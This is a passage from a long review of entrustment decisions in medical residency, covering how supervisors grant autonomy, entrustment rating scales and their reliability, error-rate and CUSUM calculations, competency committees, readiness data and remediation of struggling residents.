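A skeptic could object that these decisions depend more on the attending's temperament, or how busy the shift is, than on the resident's competence, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. In *When do supervising physicians decide to entrust residents with unsupervised tasks?*, Sterkenburg, Barach and colleagues (2010) asked anesthetists in the Netherlands when residents would be ready to do six critical procedures unsupervised. Their answers varied greatly. The question was about residents in general, so differences between individual residents can't explain the disagreement.

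Santen and colleagues studied what influences entrustment in an American emergency medicine program. They held two focus groups with faculty and two with residents, each with five to eight people. To keep the discussion concrete, they gave faculty the names of three residents and asked why they would trust one more than another. They asked residents to compare three attendings in the same way. The researchers concluded that some faculty entrust more than others, regardless of the resident, patient or setting. Participants attributed this to faculty members' tolerance of risk, confidence in their own skills and commitment to teaching. Recent experience also mattered, and one physician said that "my last miss probably plays a huge role".

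A heavy workload could lead attendings to give residents either more or less independence. One said that on a busy shift you sometimes have to send a resident to do something without you. Another gave more freedom to residents he already trusted but told the others what to do, because he had no time to let them work it out. One participant supervised less closely when a good nurse was in the room, expecting the nurse to get help if the resident did something stupid.

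*Entrustment Decision Making in the Intensive Care Unit* (Conroy, McCallister and Gustin, 2024) reports interviews with ten attendings at one American medical center, held in 2019 while they were working on the unit or within three days of finishing. The attendings said that some residents and fellows had worked alone only because the attending had a clinic elsewhere or was on call from home, rather than because of a judgment of competence. One attending called this kind of autonomy "a little bit artificial", but attendings still used the results to decide how much to trust the trainee afterwards.

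These attendings judged the team as well as the individual. They would let a resident lead a difficult family meeting because a fellow was there to help, or leave a fellow in charge because a colleague was down the hall. This is sensible for the patient, but it makes the resident's apparent independence hard to interpret. Conroy and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how often such decisions depend mainly on the trainee's competence.

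The objection is therefore largely right about single decisions. Small interview studies can't measure how much of the variation comes from the supervisor, but they leave little doubt that a considerable amount does. This variation is also hard to predict from a supervisor's background, since the survey of pediatric intensive care faculty found no relationship between demographic characteristics and the level of supervision chosen.

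The usual reply is that a program can pool many decisions by many supervisors. If one attending is always stricter than her colleagues and makes all twenty decisions about a resident, her strictness affects every decision, but if ten attendings make two decisions each, the strict and lenient ones partly cancel out. When supervisors' differences are independent, the error they cause shrinks with the square root of the number of supervisors, so using four supervisors instead of one halves it. Ten Cate and colleagues therefore want summative decisions to depend as little as possible on the particular supervisors or circumstances.

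Pooling supervision decisions works only if they contain some information about the resident's competence. A count of how often a resident worked alone may partly reflect which days the attending had clinic. Conroy and colleagues therefore prefer scales that rate how much supervision the resident should have next time, rather than how much they had.

Pooling also fails when supervisors share a bias. Gin and colleagues distinguish legitimate subjectivity, which expert judgment can't avoid, from unwanted bias such as prejudice. Two attendings may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, but neither should let a resident do less of an operation because of her gender. If most surgeons in a department gave women less operative autonomy than equally skilled men, averaging their decisions would reproduce the gap and make it look well supported. A program can look for such a gap by comparing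 the autonomy given to men and women of similar measured skill in similar operations. The pediatric survey's reassuring result about demographics concerned the supervisors, and the survey could not have found a gap like this because the researchers did not vary the fellow's gender.

A patient who needs a procedure tonight depends on one attending's judgment, so pooling judgments doesn't help. The program's list of situations that require the attending's presence limits the harm from a poor judgment, and the attending can judge better by talking to the resident before the task starts. Several attendings in Conroy's study treated this conversation almost as a negotiation. They asked about previous experience, discussed likely difficulties and agreed on who would be in the room. One said she first demonstrated her usual technique, then handed the patient back and told the trainee to call if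 the trainee felt uncomfortable or the patient didn't progress as expected.

A conversation like that gives the attending evidence about how the resident thinks and makes it easier for the resident to ask for help later. It takes skill, which the attendings said they had learned from colleagues, trainees' feedback and their own mistakes. None of the ten mentioned formal instruction in deciding how much to trust a trainee.

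## Rating performance and deciding how many observations are enough

A clinical competency committee can use an ad hoc entrustment decision as evidence about a resident only if the attending records it in a form the committee can interpret months later. Programs therefore ask supervisors to write a short rating after a piece of work, and they need to know how much to trust those ratings.

### Rating the help given or the supervision needed next time

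As van Enk and ten Cate (2020) explain in *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, a retrospective rating records how much help the supervisor gave, while a prospective rating is a judgment about how much supervision the resident should have for the next such case. The two can differ. A resident who drains an abscess without help earns the top retrospective rating, even if the attending noticed that he never asked about blood thinners and wants to be in the room next time.

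The Zwisch scale, a retrospective scale for surgery, has four levels. At "show and tell", the attending takes the resident through each step. The resident then progresses through "active help" and "passive help" to "supervision only", where the attending is there only to keep the patient safe.

Many American surgery programs record Zwisch ratings in a phone app called SIMPL, which Sun, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool*. After an operation, either the attending or the resident starts a rating and the app notifies the other. Each rates the case without seeing the other's scores, and the rating expires after 72 hours. Both choose a Zwisch level for the resident's autonomy and one of five levels for performance, from "unprepared/critical deficiency" to "exceptional performance". They also record whether the case was in the easiest,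 middle or hardest third. Rating autonomy and performance separately makes sense because an attending who is running late may take over from a resident who was doing well.

The O-SCORE, which surgeons in Ottawa developed, is also retrospective. *The Ottawa Surgical Competency Operating Room Evaluation (O-SCORE)* (2012) introduced it with 11 items, eight of which supervisors rated on a five-point scale from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". Canadian programs now use the scale well beyond surgery, but its wording fits less well there. Van Enk and ten Cate note that anesthesia supervisors in Canada and the United States must by law be present during a case, so they can hardly report that they did not need to be there.

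The Chen scale is a prospective scale designed for medical students. Supervisors in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* used a five-level version to rate how far they would trust a student "during their next patient encounter", from "not trusted to perform at all" to "trusted to perform unsupervised". *Pre-clerkship EPA assessments* used a nine-step version that starts even lower, at "Not allowed to observe". Small steps are useful for rating beginners because a coarser scale would put nearly all of them on the same one or two levels.

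Some forms don't make clear which judgment the rater should make. Australian and New Zealand anesthetists rate what supervision the trainee requires "for THIS case overall". *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* found that some supervisors allowed for complications that had not occurred, while trainees rated only what had happened. A supervisor and a trainee could therefore give different ratings even if they agreed about what happened in the case.

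### Whether the wording improves the ratings

Supporters of these scales argue that attendings already decide all day whether they can leave the room, so a form that records that decision should produce more consistent answers than one with levels such as "above average". *Entrustability Scales* (Rekman, Gofton and colleagues, 2016) cites the best-known evidence, which comes from anesthesia. Nine assessments were enough for a reliable result when attendings judged whether a trainee needed direct, indirect or distant supervision, compared with 50 when they judged trainees against what they expected at that stage of training.

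This large difference hasn't appeared in every study. Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues (2024), in *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?*, analyzed 53,565 ratings of medical students at seven institutions and found that the choice of scale had no consistent effect on reliability. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on direct observation, treats the advantage of entrustment scales as likely but unproven. Few programs have checked their own forms. In *Entrustable professional activities in medical education*, a systematic review, only 61 of the studies (12.8%) mentioned any effort to validate the assessment tools.

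### How many ratings and how many raters

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, studied 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat residents in Taiwan. Across 35 programs, 448 faculty members rated the residents on a five-level scale much like ten Cate's.

The researchers divided the variation in single ratings by its source. Lasting differences between residents accounted for only 26.9%. Another 10.8% came from some raters being stricter than others, and 10.4% from particular pairings, such as an attending who rates one resident higher than colleagues do. The largest share, 40.1%, varied from one encounter to the next. It could reflect the patient, how well the resident performed that day or the rater's inconsistency, and the researchers couldn't separate these with the data they had.

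Averaging many ratings reduces the error. Chen and colleagues measure the result with a coefficient called phi, which runs from 0 to 1:

phi = variation between residents ÷ (variation between residents + remaining error)

Each source of error shrinks in proportion to how widely the program samples it. With 20 ratings from five raters, the share from strictness falls to 10.8 ÷ 5, or 2.16, the share from pairings to 10.4 ÷ 5, or 2.08, and the share from encounters to 40.1 ÷ 20, or 2.01. Smaller sources add about 2.2 if the ratings cover five EPAs and three workplace settings. The total error is then about 8.4, which makes phi 26.9 ÷ (26.9 + 8.4), or 0.76. Thirty ratings by six raters, across six EPAs and four settings, raise phi to 0.80. Chen and colleagues suggest that about 20 well-spread ratings may be enough for a routine review and 30 for a more consequential one.

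The formula also shows why many ratings can still be poor evidence. The median resident in Taiwan had 87 ratings. If a single attending had given them all, phi would be only about 0.54, lower than the 0.65 for ten ratings from three attendings. In practice, 88% of the residents had at least 30 ratings, but only 71% also had enough raters, EPAs and settings to meet the 30-rating standard. For the median resident, one faculty member supplied 27% of the ratings and one setting supplied half.

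Even a phi of 0.76 leaves a wide margin of error. With 20 ratings, the standard error is 0.32 of a level, so the 95% range extends about 0.6 of a level in each direction. A resident who averages 3.5 could belong anywhere from 2.9 to 4.1, a range that in Taiwan includes both indirect supervision (level 3) and independent practice (level 4).

These figures probably make the ratings look more useful for entrustment decisions than they are. The residents ranged from the third to the seventh postgraduate year, and part of the variation between them was presumably seniority, which a program already knows. Distinguishing two residents in the same year is harder. The score also measures a resident's readiness across the whole specialty, whereas entrustment decisions are made separately for each activity, and 87 ratings spread over 11 EPAs average about eight per EPA.

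Results from other settings vary widely. Sun and colleagues analyzed SIMPL ratings of 4,616 surgery residents and found that a reliable assessment has to include 10 different procedures for second-year residents and 15 to 17 for those in years three to five. Senior residents need more because most perform close to the standard, so it takes more evidence to tell who is above it. Yet 52% of residents had ratings on fewer than 10 different procedures in five years. An earlier analysis of SIMPL data, which combined all years and levels of difficulty, found that 60 ratings were needed to assess autonomy and 40 to assess performance.

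Medical students are even harder to tell apart. In most of the 77 analyses by Ryan and colleagues, differences between students explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings. The median number of ratings needed for acceptable reliability was 60, with a range from three to more than 560. They concluded that such ratings can help with feedback but do not consistently justify a high-stakes decision. The evidence does not establish one correct number of observations for all trainees, but the case for using several raters is strong.

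### Faults that more ratings do not fix

Reliability measures whether repeated ratings would agree with each other. They can agree and still be wrong.

Raters are often lenient. Rekman and colleagues report that scores cluster near the top of the scale and that most residents are rated "above average". Attendings want to keep a good working relationship with residents, and a low score may require extra justification or even lead to legal action. Some programs also have little to offer a resident who fails. Changing the scale's wording may reduce this leniency. Residents in a study of the O-SCORE were comfortable with lower scores, perhaps because "not ready to do this alone yet" is easier to hear than "below average".

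Residents can also influence which cases are rated. In SIMPL, either the resident or the attending can start a rating, and if neither does within 72 hours, the case is not recorded. Suppose a resident does 50 procedures and the attending has to take over in ten of them. If the resident requests ratings for 80% of the procedures that went well but only 20% of those that went badly, the record will contain 32 good cases and two bad ones. The recorded takeover rate will be 6% instead of 20%, and it would still be 6% after 500 procedures. This can happen without dishonesty, because few people remember to open an app after a case goes badly. Residents also differ in how often they ask. *Use of learner-driven, formative, ad-hoc, prospective assessment of competence* reports that 13 physical therapy students requested no ratings and the others received between one and 23. A program can avoid these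 problems by choosing the cases itself, for example by rating every fifth procedure.

Raters don't always watch the work they rate. In *The critical role of direct observation in entrustment decisions*, Sibbald, Mansoor and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters. Before a practical exam for 16 cardiology trainees, faculty members who knew the trainees estimated from memory how much supervision each would need for a particular problem. They then watched the trainee deal with it and rated again. The second rating differed from the first in 44% of cases, and in 29% the change crossed the line between needing supervision and not needing it. Ratings went down more often than up. The ratings from observation also matched the trainees' scores on a separate written exam much better than the ratings from memory did. The study was small, but it gives good reason to distrust ratings based on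 a general impression.

Direct observation has its own weakness, because people tend to behave better when watched. *Toma de decisiones de encomienda y evaluación de las actividades profesionales confiables* (Ochoa-Parra, Holguín-Carvajal and Martínez-Borrero, 2024), a review of entrustment research, lists the trainee's wish to make a good impression among the influences on a supervisor's early trust. A resident who checks every allergy while the attending looks on may skip the check when alone at four in the morning. Before leaving him unsupervised, the attending needs evidence that he will do what observed cases show he can do. The spot checks that ten Cate and colleagues suggest can provide some evidence of that.

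Telling supervisors about a resident's past performance may bias their ratings less than many programs fear. In *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*, 57 Canadian physicians rated five videos of the same resident after receiving a positive report, a negative report or none. The reports had no overall effect on entrustment ratings. The groups of 19 physicians may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, but the result weakens the argument for hiding past performance from the next supervisor.

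### Whether ratings capture real supervision decisions

A retrospective scale measures competence only if attendings give more help to residents who need more. That is plausible in an operating room, where the attending stands across the table and takes the instrument when things go wrong. Hatala, Ginsburg and colleagues (2019), in *Entrustment Ratings in Internal Medicine Training*, doubted that this holds on hospital wards, where much of the work is not a procedure with a clear start and finish and the attending usually supervises from a distance. A rating there might not reflect any real decision about supervision.

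In *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich (2021) followed ten pairs of attendings and senior residents on internal medicine wards. They observed each pair on two days about a week apart and interviewed both members. They found no consistent relationship between an attending's opinion of the resident and the help the attending gave. One attending took over a team discussion, dealt with paperwork and treated a patient directly, all within two weeks, yet described the resident as "a very strong clinician". The attending helped because a weekend was coming and one of the cases was rare. Another attending thought less of a resident after learning that the resident had delayed important care overnight, but did not change the supervision.

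On an O-SCORE form, the strong resident would have looked weak, while the second resident, who had worked alone, might have been rated "I did not need to be there". The study was limited because its residents were volunteers and mostly capable, so their competence varied too little to show clearly whether supervision depended on it. However, the researchers chose attendings known for adjusting their supervision to the resident. If competence and supervision are only weakly related among these attendings, the relationship is unlikely to be stronger among those who supervise everyone alike.

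Hatala, Ginsburg and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Supervising the senior medical resident*, a later interview study of 19 ward physicians at three Canadian universities. The physicians decided how much of the senior resident's role to hand over, and within that role they stepped in and out of individual tasks as patients required. A form that covers a single task therefore records whether the physician stepped in, but not how much of the role they handed over.

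Prospective ratings, which Conroy and colleagues prefer, avoid part of this problem. But they are predictions, and a lenient attending can be as generous in predicting a resident's next performance as in rating the last one. Gilchrist and colleagues recommend recording the reason for the supervision. Writing "I stayed because the patient was dying" takes ten seconds and prevents the worst misreading of the rating.

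### What a run of error-free cases can show

A program can count serious errors instead of asking for opinions. If a resident has done 20 procedures without one, the observed error rate is zero, but the true rate could still be higher.

If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p) to the power n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

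upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a resident completes 20 cases without an error, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on their true error rate is about 14%. A resident with that error rate would still have a 5% chance of completing all 20 cases without an error, so the record cannot confidently rule it out. For larger numbers of cases, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the limit, where n is the number of cases.

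| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1% |

The ten observations per EPA that a program might reasonably plan can therefore rule out only a very high error rate. That is acceptable for errors that a nearby supervisor can correct. For an error that kills the patient, even after 250 cases without one, the true rate could still be as high as one death in about 83 cases. The program then has to rely on other evidence, such as the resident's knowledge and willingness to stop. A single error in 100 cases, compared with none, raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to 4.7%.

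The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative of those the resident will face later. Twenty easy cases in slim, stable patients reveal little about how the resident will handle a difficult one. Directly supervised cases are also unrepresentative if the attending quietly prevented mistakes, so the program must count every error she intercepted. Reviewers must also find the errors. If they notice only half, the upper limit on the error rate after 100 cases with no recorded errors is about 6%, not 3%.

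A program must also fix the number of cases in advance. If it restarts the count after each error and waits for 20 cases in a row without one, even a poor resident will eventually reach 20, and the 14% limit no longer holds.

### A running score for procedures

Programs usually want to follow a resident case by case and learn when performance has become good enough. The learning-curve CUSUM (cumulative sum) tracks this with a running score, starting from the assumption that the trainee is not yet competent. Each success raises the score, each failure lowers it, and the trainee counts as competent once the score crosses a preset limit, h.

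The program first chooses an acceptable failure rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* applied a version to residents in which a success adds ln[(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)] to the score and a failure adds ln(p₀ ÷ p₁), which is negative. The score can't fall below zero, so a bad start doesn't count against a trainee forever.

Take 10% as acceptable and 30% as unacceptable, the rates that *Determining the amount of training needed for competency of anesthesia trainees* used for an ultrasound skill. A success then adds ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7), or 0.25, and a failure subtracts 1.10. One failure cancels more than four successes. With h set at 2, a resident's record might look like this:

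| Cases | Result | Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Three successes | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Failure | −1.10 | 0 |
| 5–9 | Five successes | +1.26 | 1.26 |
| 10 | Failure | −1.10 | 0.16 |
| 11–17 | Seven successes | +1.76 | 1.92 |
| 18 | Success | +0.25 | 2.17 |

The resident crosses the limit at case 18. A limit of 2 keeps the example short but is too low for real use, because eight successes in a row are enough to cross it. A resident who fails 30% of the time has a 6% chance of succeeding in all of the first eight cases, and many more chances of a similar run later. A higher limit reduces these false signals but makes competent residents wait longer.

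*Applying a statistical method in transvaginal ultrasound training* used the method for endometriosis scans. Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. The operator reached the standard after 20 scans for ovarian cysts, 26 for bladder nodules, 38 for bowel nodules and 44 for nodules on the ligaments behind the womb. A flat requirement of 30 scans would have been too high for the cysts and too low for the ligaments.

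Minimum numbers can also be too low for a particular person. *Defining competency in flexible cystoscopy* used an ordinary CUSUM to follow one trainee through 383 examinations of the bladder with a flexible camera. The failure rate was 38% in the first third of the examinations, 13% in the second and 6% in the last, and the trainee needed more examinations to become competent than the suggested minimum.

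A CUSUM is reliable only if its definition of success is sound. *Learning curve for microscopic unilateral laminectomy for bilateral decompression surgery* defined success in spinal surgery by operating time, but a fast operation can still injure a nerve. *Minimum standards for training in colorectal endoscopic mucosal resection* counted a case as a success if the supervising endoscopist rated it at least 3 out of 4, so a lenient supervisor would have made trainees look competent too early.

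Skills can also decline after a trainee has reached the standard. The spinal surgery study switched to an ordinary CUSUM once the surgeon was proficient. That version starts by assuming that performance is adequate and raises an alarm when failures accumulate.

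## Granting, delaying and withdrawing autonomy by committee

The program's clinical competency committee uses the ratings, error counts and comments collected about a resident to make summative entrustment decisions. These decisions determine whether the resident may do an activity with less supervision, and each lasts for months.

### From the record to a signature

ACGME requires the committee to have at least three faculty members, review every resident's evaluations at least twice a year, and advise the program director. Members typically see supervisors' ratings, comments from nurses and other colleagues, procedure logs, exam results and any incident reports. *Investigating the Roles and Impact of Clinical Competency Committees in Graduate Medical Education* (Ekpenyong, Holmboe and colleagues) describes wide variation in how programs set up these committees. Some committees discuss every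 resident at length, while others spend most of the meeting on residents someone has already raised a concern about. The second approach saves time but can miss a quiet resident whom few attendings have watched.

The American Board of Surgery gives committees a worksheet for entrustment decisions. For each EPA, the committee chooses a level for every phase of care and enters how many assessments the resident received in the past six months and how many faculty members contributed. It then chooses an overall level and may also consider information from outside the assessments. Software can fill in the counts, but SIMPL's *Completing the ABS General Surgery EPA CCC Report* says that the committee itself must make the decision. This requirement is sensible because an average rating doesn't distinguish a clumsy stitch from a concealed mistake.

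Committees often decide on little recorded evidence. *Decision-Making Confidence of Clinical Competency Committees for Entrustable Professional Activities* (2024) examined 1,765 summative decisions about 565 residents in the surgery board's pilot. Committees had moderate or high confidence in 72.5% of them. High-confidence decisions were based on an average of 4.1 assessments, compared with 1.7 for decisions made with no confidence. It's reassuring that confidence rose with the evidence, but a resident who makes errors in half of all cases would still get through four without one about 6% of the time. Committee members know more about a resident than four forms can record. But if their confidence comes mainly from that unrecorded knowledge, an outsider can't check it and the resident can't easily dispute it.

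The committee only recommends. The program director makes the decision, signs the resident's evaluation and discusses it with the resident.

In 2007, Ten Cate and Fedde Scheele proposed that a decision to grant autonomy should end in a "statement of awarded responsibility", a dated document that names the resident, the activity and the level of supervision. For example, it might allow a resident to insert non-emergency central lines in adults under indirect supervision from March 1. She then doesn't have to earn permission from each new attending, and a nurse who doubts her authority can look it up. An attending may still insist on being present for a particular patient.

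Not all American programs issue such a document, and a committee's rating does not always change what a resident does the next day. A surgery resident whose committee considers her ready for practice usually still operates with an attending in the room, partly because of billing rules. The surgery board also uses the ratings, requiring everyone who applies for its 2028 qualifying exam to submit an EPA profile, according to the *2025 ABS Update* (2025), a bulletin from SAGES, a society of endoscopic surgeons.

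### How many residents are ready at graduation

The best figures on committee decisions come from pediatrics. Schumacher, West and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, followed 1,987 residents at 23 programs over three academic years. Committees assigned each resident a supervision level for some of the specialty's 17 EPAs. The share of graduating residents who reached the unsupervised level varied greatly:

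| Activity | Graduates at the unsupervised level |
|---|---|
| Caring for a healthy newborn | 98% |
| Managing common acute illness | 93% |
| Performing common procedures | 89% |
| Continuing care of children with chronic or complex illness | 79% |
| Resuscitating and stabilizing a patient | 77% |
| Managing the move to adult care | 70% |
| Managing common behavioral and mental health problems | 53% |

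At least 90% of graduates reached the unsupervised level in only eight of the 17 activities. For most of the clinical activities, at least 90% had reached a slightly lower level, at which a supervisor is available by telephone and reviews the findings. The difference matters little in a hospital with attendings on call, but it matters more in a rural practice where the new pediatrician is the only one in town.

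Schumacher, Michelson and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Graduating Residents' Readiness for Unsupervised Practice*, that committees judged only 414 of 1,322 graduates (31.3%) ready on all 17 EPAs. This standard is demanding because a resident who falls short on one EPA does not meet it. Committees judged at most 89% of residents ready on any single EPA, so if readiness in one activity were unrelated to readiness in another, at most about 14% (0.89 to the power 17) would be ready on all of them. The actual figure is more than twice that, so committees tend to give high levels to the same residents, or to residents of the same programs.

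The share of residents judged ready for all 17 activities rose from 18.0% in 2022 to 38.5% in 2024. Training can hardly have improved that much in two years. Committees may have become more generous or more familiar with the scale, and the paper acknowledges that factors other than residents' readiness contributed. Most of these residents still graduated with at least one activity for which their committee thought they needed supervision. Yet ACGME requires the program director to verify, at the end of training, that each graduate is able to enter autonomous practice. The two judgments are compatible only if the director is verifying the resident's overall ability, allowing for gaps in particular activities.

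In surgery, the best-known figures come from attendings' ratings of single operations, not from committees. MDedge's *Study identifies gaps in surgical trainees' readiness* reports figures that Brian George, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, presented in 2017. At 14 programs, attendings rated residents in their last six months competent in 96% of straightforward appendectomies but only 71% of partial colectomies, in which the surgeon removes part of the large bowel. The figure was 84% for the five most commonly rated core operations and 74% for the less common ones. George thought the 74% was probably the most important result. Attendings gave residents the highest level of autonomy, "supervision only", in 33% of the operations. Many residents therefore graduated with good ratings but little experience of operating without help.

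British trainees seem to gain more autonomy. *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training* found that 89.7% of final-year trainees had earned the top rating for inguinal hernia repair, and that they did 56.5% of these repairs unsupervised. But UK training takes longer, so the difference may have little to do with how supervisors make decisions.

The American Board of Surgery's EPAs are too new to have produced results for a full five-year class. *The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ratings of 9,966 residents from the EPAs' first two years of use. By the third year of residency, 65.3% of residents had an average rating of indirect supervision or higher for appendicitis operations, and 52.5% did for gallbladder operations. For colon operations and inguinal hernias, most residents reached that level only in the fourth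 year. These figures are based on averages of individual ratings and combine indirect supervision with readiness for practice, so they can't show how many residents could work alone.

The ratings are also unevenly spread across EPAs. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) reports 10,770 faculty assessments for gallbladder disease in the first year but 131 for severe pancreatitis. Faculty completed about nine assessments per resident, or roughly one for every two of the 18 EPAs. A committee deciding how much autonomy to give a resident in treating severe pancreatitis will therefore often have no assessments of that resident for that EPA.

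Readiness is much lower for complex operations. Dann, Picart and colleagues (2026), in *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, analyzed 1,694 ratings of fifth-year residents. Attendings rated them competent in 40.7% of weight-loss operations and 32.4% of operations on the esophagus and upper stomach. The surgery board doesn't count these operations among its core EPAs, and many surgeons learn them in a fellowship. More worryingly, the residency program accounted for nearly 30% of the variation in competence ratings. Some programs may train residents better, or their attendings may rate more generously.

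### Whether the ratings predict how patients fare

A committee's judgment is most useful if it predicts how a doctor's later patients will fare. Researchers have tested this mainly with Milestones ratings, which programs report to ACGME on a five-level scale, with level 4 as the graduation target. These studies therefore test the same committees' judgments but not their decisions about particular EPAs.

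The largest surgical study found no link between residents' competency ratings and their later patients' outcomes. Kendrick, Thelen and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Surgical Resident Competency Ratings With Patient Outcomes*, matched the final-year ratings of 701 general surgery residents to 12,400 operations they later performed on Medicare patients. Complications occurred in 23% of patients whose surgeons had been rated "proficient" and 22% of those whose surgeons had been rated "not yet proficient". Severe complications (9%) and deaths (5%) were equally common in both groups. Ratings of technical performance did not predict outcomes either. The study's size makes a large difference in complications unlikely, but its margin of error for deaths allows a relative difference of up to about 30%.

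Ratings of professionalism and communication are somewhat better at predicting what patients think. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, followed 9,340 physicians through their first year of practice. Of those with the lowest ratings, 4.7% had a high complaint score, compared with 2.9% of those at the graduation target and 1.6% of those above it. A low rating is a good reason to offer coaching, but it doesn't justify holding someone back on its own, since more than 95% of the lowest-rated physicians did not have a high complaint score.

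*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly modest relationship in 87,885 surveys about 1,349 primary care doctors. About 83% of patients gave the top overall score to doctors with higher milestone ratings, compared with about 80% for doctors with lower ones.

One explanation for the null result in surgery is that residents' final ratings barely differ. *The Predictive Performance of General Surgery Milestones on Post-Graduation Outcomes* (Wirtalla, Finn and colleagues, 2024) found a normal spread of scores six months into the fourth clinical year but little spread at the final assessment. Chen, Mylod and colleagues suggest that some program directors may treat level 4 as a graduation requirement, although ACGME calls it a goal. In internal medicine, *Comparison of internal medicine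 applicant and resident characteristics with performance on ACGME milestones* found that even residents with known professionalism problems scored on average only 0.12 to 0.21 of a level lower.

A narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.30 with later outcomes among all residents. If the spread of true ability is half as wide among the residents studied, the correlation falls to about 0.16. Part of this narrowing could be a sign of success, because a committee that holds back weak residents until they improve leaves fewer differences for a later study to detect. But a committee that gives everyone a 4 would produce the same null finding, so researchers can't tell from it whether a committee is screening residents well or not at all.

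Wirtalla and colleagues found that ratings from 12 to 18 months before graduation were related to later patient deaths and serious complications. In one patient care category, surgeons with worse outcomes had an average rating of 2.86, compared with 3.04 for the others. However, the researchers gave their statistical model 120 features of the ratings for only 278 surgeons, so some of the relationships may be coincidences.

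Another explanation is that programs rate residents differently. If one program gives its average graduate a 4.5 and another gives an equally good graduate a 3.8, a rating of 4.0 means a weak resident in the first program and a strong one in the second. Combining their ratings can hide a real relationship between ratings and outcomes. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings and Surgeons’ Early Outcomes* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing each resident with the average for the same program. It links the ratings of 327 new vascular surgeons to the outcomes of 4,213 repairs of bulging aortas.

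In programs with an average rating of 3.5, each extra point on a resident's rating was associated with half the odds of a major complication. The association weakened as programs' averages rose and was no longer statistically significant at 3.75, which three-quarters of the programs exceeded. Smith and colleagues suggest that stricter programs use more of the scale, which is plausible, but ratings from most programs still predicted little about complications.

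Outcomes are also hard to measure in these studies. The median surgeon in the vascular study contributed only eight operations. Major complications occurred in 9.5% of cases, so an average surgeon would expect fewer than one in eight operations, and luck has a large effect on any individual record. A new surgeon's results also depend on the nurses, the intensive care unit and whether an experienced partner is available to help.

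The evidence justifies a closer look at residents with low ratings, particularly a year or more before graduation, but it doesn't show that patients are safe with every resident who passes.

### Advancing when ready instead of on schedule

Residency programs mostly have a fixed length. A pediatric resident trains for three years and a general surgery resident for five, whether they master the work early or late. In competence-based training, residents instead train until they meet a fixed standard, however long that takes. Schumacher and colleagues argued for this in 2020, because many residents were ready for some activities well before graduation while others were still not ready when they graduated. A resident who is ready early could work unsupervised within the program, teach juniors, spend more time on weaker areas or finish sooner.

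The University of Toronto's orthopedic surgery program began a competence-based curriculum in 2009, initially as a pilot. It divided training into modules with much more intensive teaching and assessment. *Eight-year outcomes of a competency-based residency training program in orthopedic surgery* (Nousiainen et al., 2018) reported positive reactions from residents, faculty and accreditors. Some residents finished sooner, although the program had not aimed to shorten training. These results show that a demanding specialty can run such a program, but not whether its graduates' patients did better or worse than those of residents who trained for the usual time.

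Practical obstacles explain much of the slow progress elsewhere. Hospitals set rotas months in advance and rely on residents to fill them, and fellowships usually start in July. If a resident finishes in February, someone else has to cover her night shifts, and she may have no post to move to until summer. A resident who needs six more months of training needs a salary and a supervisor for that time. The surgery board is also keeping its existing requirements for time and case numbers until at least 2028, so for now its EPAs add a test of competence to those requirements without replacing them.

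### Taking autonomy away

A resident's level can also go down. ACGME's *Surgery Milestones* (2019) gives possible reasons, including an earlier score that was too high, interrupted experience with a procedure, and a significant act by the resident.

The mildest response is closer supervision. An attending can impose it immediately for one patient, and the program can extend it to every case of that type. For example, a resident who has punctured an artery while placing two central lines might need a supervisor in the room for the next ten, while continuing to admit patients under indirect supervision. If the problem is dishonesty, restricting one procedure is not enough, because indirect supervision of any activity depends on the resident reporting truthfully.

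Remediation is a written plan that covers the problem, the extra teaching and practice, who will reassess the resident, and by what date. If that fails, or the problem is serious, the program may put the resident on probation, a formal warning that the resident could lose the position. Licensing boards and future employers often ask about probation, so it can affect a doctor's career for years. As a last step, the program can refuse promotion to the next year, decline to renew the contract, or dismiss the resident. ACGME requires hospitals to provide due process for these decisions, which in practice means notice and a chance to appeal. A hospital can suspend a resident immediately if patients are in danger.

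Remediation works best when the resident still has time to benefit from it. ACGME's *Milestones PPV National Report 2025* (2025) gives program directors tables for estimating, from a resident's ratings so far, the probability that the resident will not reach level 4 by graduation. Smith and colleagues advise directors to step in if a resident has low ratings with 18 months left.

Supervisors often recognize a struggling resident and still give a passing rating. In *Failure to Fail* (2005), Dudek, Marks and Regehr interviewed clinical supervisors at the University of Ottawa, who were confident they could identify poor performance but reluctant to report it. They lacked documentation, did not know what to document, feared appeals and had few remedies available. The last two reasons also make everyday ratings lenient. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but the small score differences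 for residents with known professionalism problems are what one would expect if it were common. Han and colleagues warn that passing such residents exposes them to complaints later.

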